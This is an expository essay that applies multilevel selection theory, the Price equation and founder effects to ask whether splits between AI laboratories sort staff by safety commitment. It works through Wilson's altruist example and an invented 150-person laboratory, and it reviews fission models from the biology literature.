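# Assortative fission and founder effects in the splitting of AI labs

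## Group splits and selection between groups

Group fission is the division of one group into two or more that continue separately. It happens in insect colonies, primate troops, villages and companies. Around the end of 2020, several employees left OpenAI, the developer of the GPT language models, citing disagreement over safety, and went on to found Anthropic, a competing AI laboratory. Did splits like this one sort people by how much they cared about safety, and was the sorting strong enough to affect what the laboratories became?

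The theory of multilevel selection, from evolutionary biology, explains when such sorting matters. Selection acts at once on individuals within groups and on the groups themselves. A trait that puts its bearers at a disadvantage can therefore lose ground inside every group and still spread overall, provided that groups with more of it do better than groups with less. Selection between groups works only if the groups differ, and fission is one way they come to differ. In a random fission, who leaves has nothing to do with the trait, so the daughter group resembles its parent apart from chance differences. In an assortative fission, people with the trait are more likely to end up on the same side than they would be by chance. For AI laboratories, the trait of interest is safety commitment, meaning how much speed, pay or position a person will give up to lower the risk of catastrophe from AI.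 Because the benefit of this sacrifice goes mostly to others, safety commitment resembles the traits that biologists call altruistic.

### Two groups of altruists

Wilson (1989), in *Levels of Selection*, starts with a population of 100 organisms, half of them altruists and half selfish. Each would have 10 offspring without altruism. An altruist gives up 1 offspring and adds 5 to another organism chosen at random. It can expect 10 − 1 + 5 × 49/99 = 11.47 offspring, since each of the 49 other altruists has a 1 in 99 chance of helping it. A selfish organism can be helped by all 50 altruists, so it can expect 10 + 5 × 50/99 = 12.53. If offspring take after their parents, the altruists' share of the population falls from 0.5 to 0.478 in one generation. The gap of about 1.05 offspring is the same however many altruists there are, so the altruists' share keeps falling until they die out.

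Now take two groups of 100 with the same payoffs, one containing 20 altruists and the other 80. Selfish organisms again outbreed altruists in both, so the altruists' share falls from 0.2 to 0.184 in the first group and from 0.8 to 0.787 in the second. But the first group has 1,080 offspring and the second has 1,320, and when Wilson pools them, the altruists' share of the total has risen from 0.5 to 0.516.

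The payoffs are the same in both cases, but most altruists now live among other altruists, so more of the help goes to altruists. The result requires several groups with different shares of altruists, and the groups with more altruists must produce more offspring. That advantage between groups must also be large enough to outweigh the loss within them.

Wilson adds in a footnote that pooling the offspring makes biological sense only if the groups physically mix at some stage or compete to found new groups. If the two groups stay sealed off, the altruists' share falls towards zero in each, and so eventually in the total. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* entry, biologists in the 1960s came to see the free-rider's advantage inside every group as the main weakness of group selection as an explanation of altruism. Richard Dawkins later called this problem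 "subversion from within". For altruism to last, something has to keep renewing the differences between groups, and fission might do this.

### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price found a way to separate the two processes exactly. In the form that Shelton and Michod (2020), in *Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, give, with slightly simpler notation, his equation for two levels is:

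ΔZ = Cov(Wᵢ, Zᵢ)/W + E[Cov(wᵢⱼ, zᵢⱼ)]/W + E[wᵢⱼ Δzᵢⱼ]/W

Here zᵢⱼ is the trait of member j of group i, which in Wilson's example is 1 for an altruist and 0 for a selfish organism, and wᵢⱼ is that member's success (its number of offspring). Zᵢ and Wᵢ are the average trait and success in group i, and Z and W are the averages over the whole population. Δ is the change from one generation to the next. E is an average, and Cov is a covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Each group counts in proportion to its number of members.

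The first term measures selection between groups, that is, whether groups with more of the trait are more successful. In Wilson's example, the groups average 10.8 and 13.2 offspring per member, each 1.2 from the overall average of 12. Their shares of altruists are each 0.3 from the average of 0.5. The covariance is 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36, and dividing by 12 gives +0.030.

The second term measures selection within groups. It is the covariance between trait and success inside each group, averaged over the groups. It is negative, at −0.014, because altruists do worse than their neighbours in every group. The two terms add up to +0.016, the rise from 0.5 to 0.516.

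The third term covers any difference between offspring and their parents. It is zero in Wilson's example, and modellers often set it to zero. That would be a strong assumption for people, because an employee who joins a cautious organisation and becomes more cautious there changes the average without any selection.

Price's equation does not require genes or births. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, notes that it also has uses outside evolutionary biology, since it needs only two collections and a mapping from "parents" in one to "offspring" in the other. In an AI lab, an employee's success could be the number of people they recruit or win over. The group-level term may also have more scope in culture than in genetics. Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009), in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope for the evolution of large-scale human prosociality*,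 compared genetic and cultural differences between neighbouring human groups and concluded that selection on large groups is more plausible for cultural variation than for genetic variation.

### How far groups differ

The between-group term has another form, which Bourrat (2024), in *Independence and the Levels of Selection*, uses and which makes the role of group differences plain:

Cov(Wᵢ, Zᵢ) = β × Var(Zᵢ)

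β is the slope of the line that relates a group's success to its average trait. Var(Zᵢ) is the between-group variance, the average squared distance of the group averages from the overall average. In Wilson's example β is 4, because a group made up wholly of altruists produces 4 more offspring per member than a group with none (5 received, less the 1 given up). The between-group variance is 0.3² = 0.09, and 4 × 0.09 recovers the 0.36 above. When all groups have the same average, the variance is zero and so is the whole term, however much good altruists do for their groups. Selection between groups then has nothing to choose between.

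A population with equal numbers of altruists and selfish organisms has a total variance of 0.25. In Wilson's example, 0.09 of that is variance between the two groups, and the remaining 0.16 is within-group variance, the spread of individuals around their own group's average. F is the ratio of between-group variance to total variance, here 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. It is 0 when all groups have the same average and 1 when each group is uniform and the groups differ.

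The same 100 altruists and 100 selfish organisms could have fallen into two groups in other ways. With Wilson's payoffs, the results after one generation are these:

| Altruists' share in the two groups | F | Between-group term | Within-group term | Altruists' share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.022 | 0.478 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.04 | +0.003 | −0.021 | 0.482 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.36 | +0.030 | −0.014 | 0.516 |
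| 0 and 1 | 1 | +0.083 | 0 | 0.583 |

In the top row, the division into groups makes no difference, and altruists do just as badly as in a single population. A modest difference between groups barely helps them. As F rises, the between-group term grows and the within-group term shrinks, because selfish individuals have fewer altruists nearby to exploit. The value of F at which the between-group term exceeds the within-group term depends on the trait's cost and benefit.

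F measures how much groups differ in a trait, not the level of the trait. It would be 0 if every AI laboratory had the same average commitment to safety, whether that average was high or low.

### When the group itself makes a difference

The between-group term of the Price equation can be positive even when groups have no effect on their members. Shelton and Michod illustrate this with deer. Suppose that fast deer survive better regardless of which deer they live with. If we divide the deer into arbitrary herds, herds with a high average speed will do better and the between-group term will be positive, although no deer gains from the speed of its neighbours. Biologists call such collections pseudo-groups. Laboratories could also be pseudo-groups, if careful researchers do better work wherever they are employed and a laboratory with many of them prospers for that reason alone.

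An alternative method, contextual analysis, is a regression that estimates how an individual's success depends on its own trait and, separately, on the average trait of its group. It correctly gives a group effect of zero for the deer. For Wilson's altruists, being an altruist reduces an individual's offspring by 1.05, while moving from a group without altruists to one full of them adds 5.05. The individual and group effects contribute −0.022 and +0.038 to the change, which again add up to +0.016. However, Shelton and Michod explain that contextual analysis can indicate group selection even when all the groups are equally successful, which many theorists find hard to accept.

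The total change is not in doubt, but there is more than one legitimate way to divide it between levels. Bourrat argues that neither method isolates two independent forces, because a group's average is calculated from its members' traits. Changing one individual therefore usually changes the strength of selection at both levels.

Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2002), in *Individualist and Multi-level Perspectives on Selection in Structured Populations*, show that selection in structured populations can even be described without group success. Their first description gives each type of individual a success that depends on the make-up of its group. Their second gives each group a total output and each type a share of it. Each set of numbers can be computed from the other, so the two descriptions contain the same information. Making a prediction from either one also requires knowing how the types are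 distributed among groups. A split changes this distribution, which is the same in both descriptions.

### Counting members and counting groups

In Wilson's example, a group succeeds by having many offspring, regardless of how those offspring are later organised. One could instead measure its success by how many new groups it produces. Biologists call the first approach multilevel selection 1 and the second multilevel selection 2. Gardner repeats an example from the philosopher Samir Okasha in which the two measures give different results. Group A produces twelve offspring who form four groups of three, and group B produces twelve who form three groups of four. The two are equally successful by number of offspring, but A is more successful by number of new groups.

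Bourrat (2023), in *Multilevel selection 1, multilevel selection 2, and the Price equation*, sets out the equation for the second way of counting. In the notation used above it is:

ΔZ = Cov(Yᵢ, Zᵢ)/Y + E[Yᵢ ΔZᵢ]/Y

Yᵢ is the number of new groups that come from group i, Y is the average of Yᵢ across groups, and ΔZᵢ is the average trait of those new groups minus that of group i. Z is now an average over groups, with small and large groups weighted equally. The first term is positive if groups with more of the trait produce more groups. The second measures any tendency of new groups to differ from their parents.

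Fission matters most to this second count, because a company that hires ten thousand people is still one group, but ten people who leave to start another company create a second group. Suppose a laboratory has 100 staff, 50 of them strongly committed to safety, and 10 people, 9 of them committed, leave to start a new one. Across both laboratories, 50 of the 100 people are still committed. But the committed share is 0.90 in the new laboratory and 41 out of 90, or 0.46, in the old one, so the average over laboratories has risen from 0.50 to 0.68. The whole change comes from who left and appears in the second term. If the leavers had been a random sample, the expected change would have been zero.

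Okasha holds that the two kinds of multilevel selection are different processes in nature, while Bourrat treats them as two perspectives on a single process. Bourrat argues that if groups cannot grow without limit, a type that produces more members in the long run must also produce more groups, so the two counts converge. Gardner reaches a similar conclusion by defining success as the expected long-term contribution to future generations, which is the same whether summed over daughter individuals or daughter groups.

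Their argument is persuasive for organisms but less useful for laboratories. Bourrat allows that counting members and counting groups can give different results where groups have no size limit, as when one type triples its members while forming two groups and another only doubles its members while forming three. An AI laboratory has no natural size at which it must divide, and the record of splits covers only a few years, which is far too short to be a long run. One laboratory may gain most of the staff while another produces most of the new companies, so it makes sense to keep both counts.

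### What a laboratory split would need

A split matters in this sense only if the people who leave differ from those who stay. Otherwise it adds a group but almost no between-group variance. The reasons people give for leaving are evidence of a difference, but they do not show how large it is. A group may leave over safety and still include many people who simply followed their colleagues.

The difference must also last long enough for selection between groups to act on it. A new laboratory hires, its early staff leave or change their minds, and people move between existing laboratories, which biologists would call migration. Any of these can bring the averages back together. A founder effect is a lasting difference between a new group and its parent that comes from who the few founders were.

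Finally, the difference must affect how the groups build and release AI systems, how fast they grow, or how often they split again. The slope β in the equations represents this effect, and if it is zero, there is no selection between two laboratories even if they are perfectly sorted. This is also the easiest condition to misjudge. Gardner warns that a trait can appear to bring success merely because it is common among individuals who are well placed for other reasons. If the people who left a laboratory over safety were also among its most senior researchers, their new company might flourish because of their skill and reputation, and an observer who compared only safety commitment and growth would wrongly attribute the growth to safety commitment.

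## How much difference a split creates: chance against sorting

Ten people who leave an organisation of 150 will rarely match its overall makeup exactly, even if they are chosen by lottery. Some difference between leavers and stayers is normal, so anyone claiming that a split sorted people must first estimate how much difference chance alone would have produced.

In a random fission, every group of leavers of a given size is equally likely. Some models of human settlement use this rule. In one, from *Sex-linked genetic diversity originates from persistent sociocultural processes at microgeographic scales*, a village grows to a fixed size, and then a set number of randomly chosen people leave to form a new one.

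In an assortative fission, people with the trait can gather in either the parent group or the daughter group. A company splits assortatively whether its most cautious or its least cautious employees leave.

### The founder effect

The biologist Ernst Mayr described the founder effect in 1942 to explain why small, isolated populations often vary so little. A new population may descend from a single pair or one fertilised female, who bring only a fraction of the parent population's variety. Mayr's example, quoted in Tim Tyler's *The Founder Selection Effect*, was the reef heron, which can be grey or white. White birds make up about 10 to 30% of the population over most of the range. The proportions differ at the edges of the range, where all the herons are grey on the Marquesas Islands and in New Zealand, but half are white on the Tuamotu Islands. Mayr thought the founders' genes very probably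 explained these differences.

Luck could easily produce such a pattern. If 20% of the parent population is white, a random group of five birds contains no white bird with probability 0.8⁵, or 0.33, and a random pair contains none with probability 0.64. (An exact calculation would also have to allow for birds that carry genes for a colour they do not show.)

Many later definitions make chance part of the concept. *BRCA1/2 potential founder variants in the Jordanian population*, for instance, describes founders as people "randomly withdrawn" from an ancestral population, whose descendants then multiply quickly. This is how some rare inherited disorders became common among the Amish and the Hutterites. Tyler objects that founders are often a non-random sample. Animals may reach a distant island because they swim better, carry more fat or have more stamina than the average member of their species.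 He offers plausible examples but no measurements, though his logical point is sound. Mayr's passage attributes the difference to who the founders were, without specifying how they became founders. A founder effect can therefore arise by chance or by sorting, and the new population may look the same either way.

Sorting can also happen after the founders arrive. *Variable jackpot individuals provide most alleles for repeated, rapid adaptation to freshwater* describes three lakes in which sea-going sticklebacks adapted to fresh water. In each lake, a small subset of the founders supplied most of the useful gene variants, because most founders reproduced poorly. Chance and selection probably both helped narrow the population.

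In 1954 Mayr went further and proposed that a founding event could change the direction of later evolution. Genes that had done well alongside the parent population's other genes might do badly in the new mixture, and he called the resulting upheaval a genetic revolution. Templeton (1980), in *The Theory of Speciation VIA the Founder Principle*, revised the idea so that founder events had such effects only under some conditions. Washington University in St. Louis' *Founder Events and Speciation* (2006) reports that the original theory still had many detractors half a century later. Field evidence is hard to collect because comparable foundings are few. *Lessons from a natural experiment* compares cichlid fish in six crater lakes and finds that body shape diverged more where there had been fewer founders, but a single lake accounts for most of that correlation. The arithmetic of a split concerns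 only who is in each group on the day they separate, so it does not depend on Mayr's stronger claim.

### The arithmetic of one split

Suppose that a parent group has N members, and a share p of them has the trait. Then n people leave, and a share q of the leavers has it. The parent group started with Np people with the trait and loses nq of them, so the share among the stayers is:

s = (Np − nq)/(N − n)

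Subtracting p from both sides shows how far the stayers have moved:

s − p = −[n/(N − n)](q − p)

The minus sign means that the two groups' averages shift in opposite directions. If the leavers average higher on the trait than the parent group did, the stayers average lower. When the stayers outnumber the leavers, their average shifts less, because the same total difference is spread over more people.

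To find the between-group variance, we take the squared distance of each group's share from p and weight it by the group's share of the members:

(n/N)(q − p)² + [(N − n)/N](s − p)² = [n/(N − n)](q − p)²

The total variance of a trait that people either have or lack is p(1 − p). F is the first variance divided by the second:

F = [n/(N − n)] × (q − p)²/[p(1 − p)]

This is also the square of the correlation between having the trait and leaving.

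Under random fission, q is the share in a random sample of n people. Its expected value is p, and its variance is [p(1 − p)/n] × [(N − n)/(N − 1)]. The first factor is the usual variance of a sample proportion, and the second corrects for the fact that nobody can leave twice. If we put this variance in place of (q − p)² in the formula for F, almost everything cancels:

Expected F = 1/(N − 1)

The result is the same however common the trait is and however many people leave. The smaller the group of leavers, the further its share of people with the trait tends to be from p, but the fewer people it contains, and these two effects balance exactly.

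Chance creates more difference between the pieces when a group breaks into more of them. If a group of N members splits at random into k pieces, the expected F is (k − 1)/(N − 1). *Minor variations in multicellular life cycles have major effects on adaptation* (Isaksson, Brännström and Libby, 2023) models filaments of 16 cells that break into 2, 4, 8 or 16 equal fragments. If the cells fell into fragments at random, the expected F would be 0.07, 0.20, 0.47 and 1, respectively. It reaches 1 with 16 fragments because a single cell cannot contain any variety. Cells in a real filament sit next to their close relatives, so the fragments would usually be more uniform than these figures suggest.

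The same formula covers traits that vary by degree, such as safety commitment. If d is the gap between the leavers' average and the parent group's average, measured in standard deviations of the parent group, then F = [n/(N − n)]d². The expected value of F under random fission is still 1/(N − 1).

### An illustrative laboratory of 150 people

Take an invented laboratory with 150 staff, of whom 30, or 20%, are strongly committed to safety. Ten people leave and start another laboratory.

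If the ten founders leave at random, the expected F is 1/149, or about 0.007. The expected share of committed people in the new laboratory is 20%, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. There is a 10% chance that none of the ten is committed and an 11% chance that four or more are, which would be at least twice the parent's share. With so few founders, even a large difference in composition is weak evidence of sorting. If 75 people left at random instead, the standard deviation would be only 3 points.

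Now suppose that six of the ten leavers are committed. F is (10/140) × 0.4²/0.16, or about 0.07, ten times the random expectation. Of the 30 committed people, 20% left, against 3% of the other 120, so committed people were six times as likely to leave. If the ten leavers were chosen by lottery, six or more of them would be committed in about one split in 200. That is fairly strong evidence of sorting if the observer had no reason to expect an unusual split. It is much weaker if someone picked this one out of many departures because it was unusual.

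If all ten leavers are committed, F is (10/140) × 0.8²/0.16, or about 0.29, and the odds against this happening by lottery are about 39 million to one. This is the highest F possible with ten leavers, and it is well below 1 because 20 committed people remain. F would reach 1 only if all 30 committed people left and nobody else did.

In all of these cases there are still 30 committed people among 150, but the split has changed who works with whom. Before it, everybody belonged to a laboratory in which 20% were committed. After six committed people and four others leave, the average committed person belongs to a laboratory in which 25.7% are committed, and the average uncommitted person to one in which 18.6% are. The gap between these figures, 0.071, is F. F therefore measures how much larger a share of colleagues with the trait people who have it work among than people who don't, counting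 each person as a member of their own group.

Each extra committed person who joins the new laboratory leaves the old one with one fewer. A proportional share of the ten leavers would have included two committed people, but six left, so the old laboratory has 24 instead of 28. Those four extra people raise the new laboratory's committed share by 40 points, to 60%, but lower the old one's by only 3 points, to 17%, because the old laboratory is much larger. If all ten leavers are committed, the old laboratory's share falls to 14%. This kind of fall in the average among those who stay is called evaporative cooling.

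### When each laboratory counts equally

These values of F give each person equal weight, so a laboratory of ten counts for little beside one of 140. Counting groups equally, as when the unit of interest is the laboratory, gives a different answer. The two groups' shares differ by q − s, and each lies half that distance from the midpoint between them, so the between-group variance is (q − s)²/4. Compared with the variance weighted by members, this is larger by a factor of:

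N²/[4n(N − n)]

For ten leavers out of 150, the factor is about 4. The overall average is now the midpoint m between the two shares, so the total variance also changes, to m(1 − m). The table gives F for the invented laboratory under both ways of counting.

| Committed leavers | Committed stayers | F, weighted by members | F, groups equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 30 of 140 (21%) | 0.02 | 0.12 |
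| 2 of 10 | 28 of 140 (20%) | 0 | 0 |
| 6 of 10 | 24 of 140 (17%) | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| 10 of 10 | 20 of 140 (14%) | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Average over random splits | 28 of 140 (20%) | 0.007 | 0.03 |

Equal weighting magnifies the effects of both chance and sorting, so a high value in the last column has to be compared with the figure for a random split.

The choice matters much less when a group divides into parts of similar size, and it makes no difference when the two parts are equal. *Modelling Animal Group Fission Using Social Network Dynamics* (Sueur and Maire, 2014) lists eight primate groups that split in two, with the smaller part containing between 28% and 44% of the animals. At those proportions, the two versions of the between-group variance differ by less than a quarter. A company that loses a small founding team splits much less evenly.

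Weighting laboratories by their number of members suits questions about people, such as how many cautious researchers work among other cautious researchers. Weighting them equally works better when each laboratory decides for itself what to build and release, but it counts a new laboratory of ten people as much as one of 140, even before the new one has built anything.

### Leaving with friends

People may leave together because they are friends, teammates or relatives. If people who are close also share the trait, the split will look as though the trait had sorted them.

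In Sueur and Maire's model, social ties alone can turn a temporary separation into a permanent split. Each day, every animal in a group of 10 or 20 chooses between two feeding areas. Its chance of choosing an area is its own inclination to go there plus an amount that grows with its ties to the animals already there. Animals that feed in the same place then strengthen their ties to each other and weaken their ties to the rest. The split counts as irreversible once every animal spends 95% of its social time with its own side.

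All the animals begin with equally strong ties, so two completely separate sides can form even if their members didn't differ at first. By symmetry, a trait that isn't in the model, such as coat colour, would be distributed between the sides by chance, and its expected F would still be 1/(N − 1). Tight friendships within each side of a split are therefore not evidence that people sorted themselves by a trait.

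Ties do separate people by a trait when the people they connect are alike in that trait. Suppose the invented laboratory consists of 30 teams of five, with everybody committed to safety in six teams and nobody in the other 24. Two whole teams leave, chosen by lottery. The chance that all ten leavers are committed is then one in 29, compared with one in 39 million if ten people were drawn individually. In about a third of splits, exactly half the leavers are committed. The expected F rises from 1/149 to 5/145, or about 0.03. In general it is c/(N − c) for uniform teams of c people, so moving in teams of five has much the same effect as shrinking the laboratory to 30 independent individuals. If committed people were scattered across the teams at random, moving in teams would make no difference.

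The same reasoning applies to families and inherited traits. Lineal fission, in which relatives stay together, makes groups differ more than random fission does, as Guyon, Guez and colleagues (2024) note in *Patrilineal segmentary systems provide a peaceful explanation for the post-Neolithic Y-chromosome bottleneck*. The review *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* treats association between relatives and association between bearers of a trait as two ways to increase variation between groups and strengthen selection.

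Whether people sorted themselves by following friends or by another route makes no difference to the between-group variance on the day of the split. It does matter for predicting the next split, because people who follow their friends will divide according to their friendships at that time. It also matters for explaining how the groups differ, because a departing team also takes its shared skills and seniority with it.

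Following friends can also weaken sorting. *Increased Exploration Capacity Promotes Group Fission in Gregarious Foraging Herbivores* reports 127 splits in herds of grazing animals, of which 86 began when one animal walked away, whether or not others followed. A departure from the invented laboratory might begin similarly, with four committed people leaving over safety and six colleagues following for unrelated reasons. By chance, about one of the six followers would also be committed. Five of the ten leavers would then be committed, and F would be about 0.04, compared with 0.29 if all ten were committed.

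Comparing people with the same ties is one way to tell the two kinds of sorting apart. If the trait itself matters, team members with it should leave more often than teammates without it, and people with the trait should also leave teams whose other members stay. This comparison fails when everyone in a team has the trait, which may be common because organisations often group people by interest. If a company puts its most safety-minded researchers in one team and that team later leaves together, perhaps out of loyalty to its manager, the sorting already done inside the company becomes a difference between two companies.

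### When mixed groups split more often

A group's composition may also affect whether it splits. Nair, Senthilnathan and colleagues (2019), in *Fission-fusion dynamics and group-size dependent composition in heterogeneous populations*, model a population of two types of animal in groups that repeatedly merge and divide. They assume, based on earlier simulations of moving groups, that mixed groups are less stable. If a share x of a group belongs to one type, the group splits at a basic rate plus δx(1 − x), where δ sets how much mixture matters. Since x(1 − x) is the variance within the group, the most varied groups split fastest. With a basic rate of 1 and δ at 16, the top of the range they consider, an evenly mixed group splits five times as often as a uniform one.

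Nair and colleagues found that, in simulations of 10,000 animals, small groups usually consist almost entirely of one type, while groups above a critical size contain both types in roughly the proportions of the whole population. They attribute this to two opposing effects. Large groups tend to be mixed because there are far more ways to assemble a large mixed group than a large uniform one. But mixed groups keep splitting, and although no single split is biased towards uniform daughter groups, repeated splits make the pieces smaller and more uniform.

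The model's rule for dividing a group, however, is unbiased in a weaker sense than random fission. It draws the number of leavers separately for each type, and every number is equally likely. In a group with 50 of each type, a departure of 45 from one type and 5 from the other is as likely as a departure of 25 from each. Random fission, which chooses leavers by a lottery among individuals, would almost never produce the 45 and 5 departure. For this group, the expected F from one split is close to 0.2 under the model's rule and 0.01 under random fission, and the model's value hardly falls as the group gets larger. Every split in the model therefore involves a good deal of sorting, and repeated chance alone does not explain the uniformity of the small groups.

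Real groups may sort themselves even more. According to Nair and colleagues, other simulations and some fieldwork indicate that mixed groups tend to split into uniform daughter groups. They expect that adding this tendency to their model would raise the critical size, so larger groups would also be dominated by one type. If companies behave the same way, splits will come disproportionately from companies with serious internal disagreement, where there is the most variance to divide. An average over observed splits would then overstate how much difference a split would make in a typical company.

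Sorting also depends on how reliably others can recognise the trait. *An efficient method for sorting and selecting for social behaviour* (2016) describes simulations that rank groups by their collective behaviour and sort individuals over 25 rounds. Half of the variation in behaviour comes from consistent differences between individuals, and the rest from the same individual behaving differently on different occasions. The variance between groups rises mostly during the first 15 rounds, and in some conditions this inconsistency slows the sorting considerably. A company split is a single round in which people choose sides according to what they know of one another at the time, and a colleague who speaks strongly about safety in a dispute may later give up very little for it.

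## When splitting lets a costly trait spread

Sorting can make two groups differ, but not by enough for a costly trait to spread. The F that the trait needs depends on how much its bearers lose and how much their group gains.

### The basic condition

Suppose each person with the trait gives up C units of success and creates a benefit of B, which all members of the group, including the giver, share equally. If a fraction Zᵢ of group i has the trait, every member of that group receives B × Zᵢ. People with the trait therefore end up worse off by C than the others in their group.

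When groups differ, however, people with the trait belong on average to groups where it is more common, and F is the size of that gap. They therefore receive B × F more than people without the trait, and pay C. They do better overall if BF is greater than C, or:

C/B < F

The Price equation gives the same result. If V is the total variance in the trait, the between-group covariance is (B − C)FV and the within-group covariance is −C(1 − F)V. Their sum is (BF − C)V.

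Although Wilson's altruists help only others, the condition applies to them if we use the cost of 1.05 and benefit of 5.05 from contextual analysis. They need an F of at least 0.208, so they would just maintain their overall share in two equal-sized groups with 27% and 73% altruists.

If ten people leave the invented 150-person laboratory at random, the expected F is 0.007, and the group would have to gain about 149 times the trait's cost for the trait to spread. If six of the ten leavers are committed, the required gain falls to 14 times the cost. If all ten are committed, F is 0.29 and the required gain is only 3.5 times the cost.

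Even the figure of 149 is too generous to random fission. Cooper and Wallace (2001), in *Group Selection and the Evolution of Altruism*, derive the condition for equal groups of n members who help one another but get nothing back from their own help. In the notation used here, it is:

C/B < (nF − 1)/(n − 1)

Groups drawn at random from a large population have an expected F of 1/n. This makes the right-hand side zero, so no benefit would be large enough for the trait to spread. The same is true of a random split of 150 people, where the expected F is 1/149 only because each person is counted as one of their own colleagues.

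The condition C/B < F assumes that each committed person adds the same benefit to the group, whether they are the first or the tenth. It also assumes that offspring resemble their parents, or recruits the people who brought them in, that groups grow in proportion to their success, and that each group competes equally with all the others. The condition covers only one round, and the trait needs new differences between groups to keep spreading.

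B includes only what the group itself gains. A lower risk of catastrophe benefits the staff of careless and careful laboratories equally, so it doesn't increase the proportion of careful people. For safety commitment, B would have to be something a laboratory keeps for itself, such as its customers' trust or a hiring advantage.

### Fission as a source of variation

In a 2024 paper, *Fission as a source of variation for group selection*, Burton Simon, Yaroslav Ispolatov and Michael Doebeli examined fission itself as a source of differences between groups. Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, split groups in a similar way and explain the parameter that controls how different the daughter groups are.

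Each individual in the model has a level of cooperation between 0 and 1. When a group splits, the model sorts its members into ten bands by level of cooperation and divides each band separately between two daughter groups. On average, each daughter gets half of each band, and the parameter r sets how far the division can stray from half. In a band of w members, the number who go to the first daughter has a variance of r²w/4. At r = 0 the two daughters are identical, and at r = 1 they differ as much as if every member had tossed a coin to decide which one to join.

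For small r, the 2024 paper found that the variance between the daughters is proportional to r². By the arithmetic of a single split, a group of N members then produces an F of roughly r²/N. Groups in the 2026 model have about 100 members, so F is about 0.01 at r = 1 and 0.04 at r = 2. Doubling r cuts the benefit that a costly trait needs from about 100 times its cost to about 25 times. (At high values of r the formula overstates F, because a daughter can't receive more members of a band than the band contains.)

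We would expect r to be above 1 if similar people left in clumps. Clumps of four, for example, correspond to r = 2. This is still not full sorting, because the model divides each band independently, so the most cooperative band may go mostly to one daughter while the next most cooperative goes mostly to the other. If people sorted themselves by cooperation, both bands would go mostly to the same daughter, and the daughters would differ more.

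Raising r increases cooperation in the simulations, as it did in the team's earlier models without spatial structure. Ispolatov and colleagues attribute the increase to the larger variance between groups. Uniform daughters should also lose cooperation more slowly, because in the team's approximation for weak selection, average cooperation within a group falls at a rate proportional to the variance among its members.

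### Groups that split when they are full

In the best-known model of group selection by fission, from Traulsen and Nowak's *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (2006), splitting depends on group size. Individuals reproduce faster if their neighbours help them. A group that reaches its maximum size either loses a random member or, with a small probability, divides at random into two. Whenever a group divides, another one disappears, so the number of groups stays constant. Groups of altruists grow faster and so divide more often, although no rule rewards a group directly.

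If selection is weak and groups rarely split, altruism has the advantage when:

b/c > 1 + n/m

Here b and c are the benefit and cost of an altruistic act, n is the maximum group size and m is the number of groups. With groups of up to 100 members, the benefit must exceed 1.1 times the cost if there are 1,000 groups, and 11 times the cost if there are ten.

Altruism can spread here even though the splits are random, because groups split so rarely. Between splits, chance births and deaths usually make a group entirely altruistic or entirely selfish, so F is close to 1 before anyone leaves. A company could hardly become uniform this way, because under chance alone a group of 100 that began evenly divided would need about 70 complete turnovers of its membership.

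A long wait before splitting also hurts altruism when selection inside groups is stronger. In *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model*, organisms form colonies although no rule makes them do so, and the colonies reproduce by dividing in two. Defectors (individuals who take help without giving any) eventually take over every colony, so altruism can last only if altruistic colonies divide before that happens.

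### Founding groups and chosen associates

A small founding group is more likely to be uniform, but it may lack something it needs. *Multilevel selection favors fragmentation modes that maintain cooperative interactions in multispecies communities* (Henriques, van Vliet and Doebeli, 2021) examines this trade-off in simulated groups of cells. Some cells grow more slowly because they produce a shared resource, and mutation occasionally turns a producer into a cheater. The researchers varied the number and size of the fragments each group broke into, and measured the highest mutation rate the community could survive.

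When all the cells belonged to one species, single-cell founders worked best, because a cheater that founds a group alone has nobody to exploit and a producer's group starts without cheaters. When cells depended on products from several other species, a single founder could not supply them all, so larger fragments did better unless cells could migrate between groups and bring in the missing species. In the filaments that Isaksson and colleagues model, small changes in the number or size of fragments can determine whether an altruistic or a selfish trait takes over.

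A new company has a similar problem. Ten safety researchers who agree completely will still need engineers, managers and people who can raise money. The more they lower their standard for commitment when filling these roles, the lower F will be.

The biologists David Sloan Wilson and Lee Dugatkin argued in 1997 that choosing associates could produce large differences between groups, even among unrelated individuals. Everyone, including the selfish, would rather belong to a group of altruists. If altruists can recognise one another and turn others away, they will end up together, and selfish individuals will have to group with each other.

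Assortative fission can create far more variance between groups than a random split. If safety commitment follows a bell curve and a company splits exactly at the median, F would be 0.64, and the trait would spread if its benefit to the group were more than about 1.6 times its cost. If the company instead splits by how committed people appear, and half the variation in appearance is unrelated to actual commitment, F falls to 0.32. That is still more than 40 times the value expected from a random split of a company of 150.

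F summarises these differences in one number, but the most cooperative groups can matter more than the rest. Cooney (2020), in *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation*, describes a very large number of groups with an equation for how the distribution of cooperators changes over time. When cooperation has a cost c and a benefit b, it persists only if competition between groups, relative to competition within them, is stronger than:

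cθ/(b − c)

θ describes how scarce almost wholly cooperative groups are at the start. It is 1 if groups are spread evenly from no cooperators to all cooperators, and 2 if their density falls linearly to zero at the cooperative end. Going from 1 to 2 doubles the strength of competition that cooperation needs. Cooney also finds that cooperation benefits when cooperators interact mainly with each other inside their groups, so the two kinds of structure reinforce each other.

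### Is chance variation ever enough?

A long-standing objection to group selection is that randomly formed groups differ too little from one another unless they are very small. *The Efficacy of Group Selection is Increased by Coexistence Dynamics within Groups* (Powers, Penn and Watson, 2012) reports that biologists usually conclude from this that group selection requires non-random grouping, most often through kinship.

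Random differences can build up if groups stay separate for long enough. Cooper and Wallace found in simulations that altruism could survive among randomly formed groups that stayed isolated for several generations before mixing. No group had to consist entirely of altruists, although earlier models had seemed to require this.

Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, distinguishes two ways that new groups form. In a migrant pool, the offspring of successful groups mix before forming new groups, which erases the differences between groups every round. In a propagule pool, as in fission, each new group descends from one parent group, so differences can accumulate.

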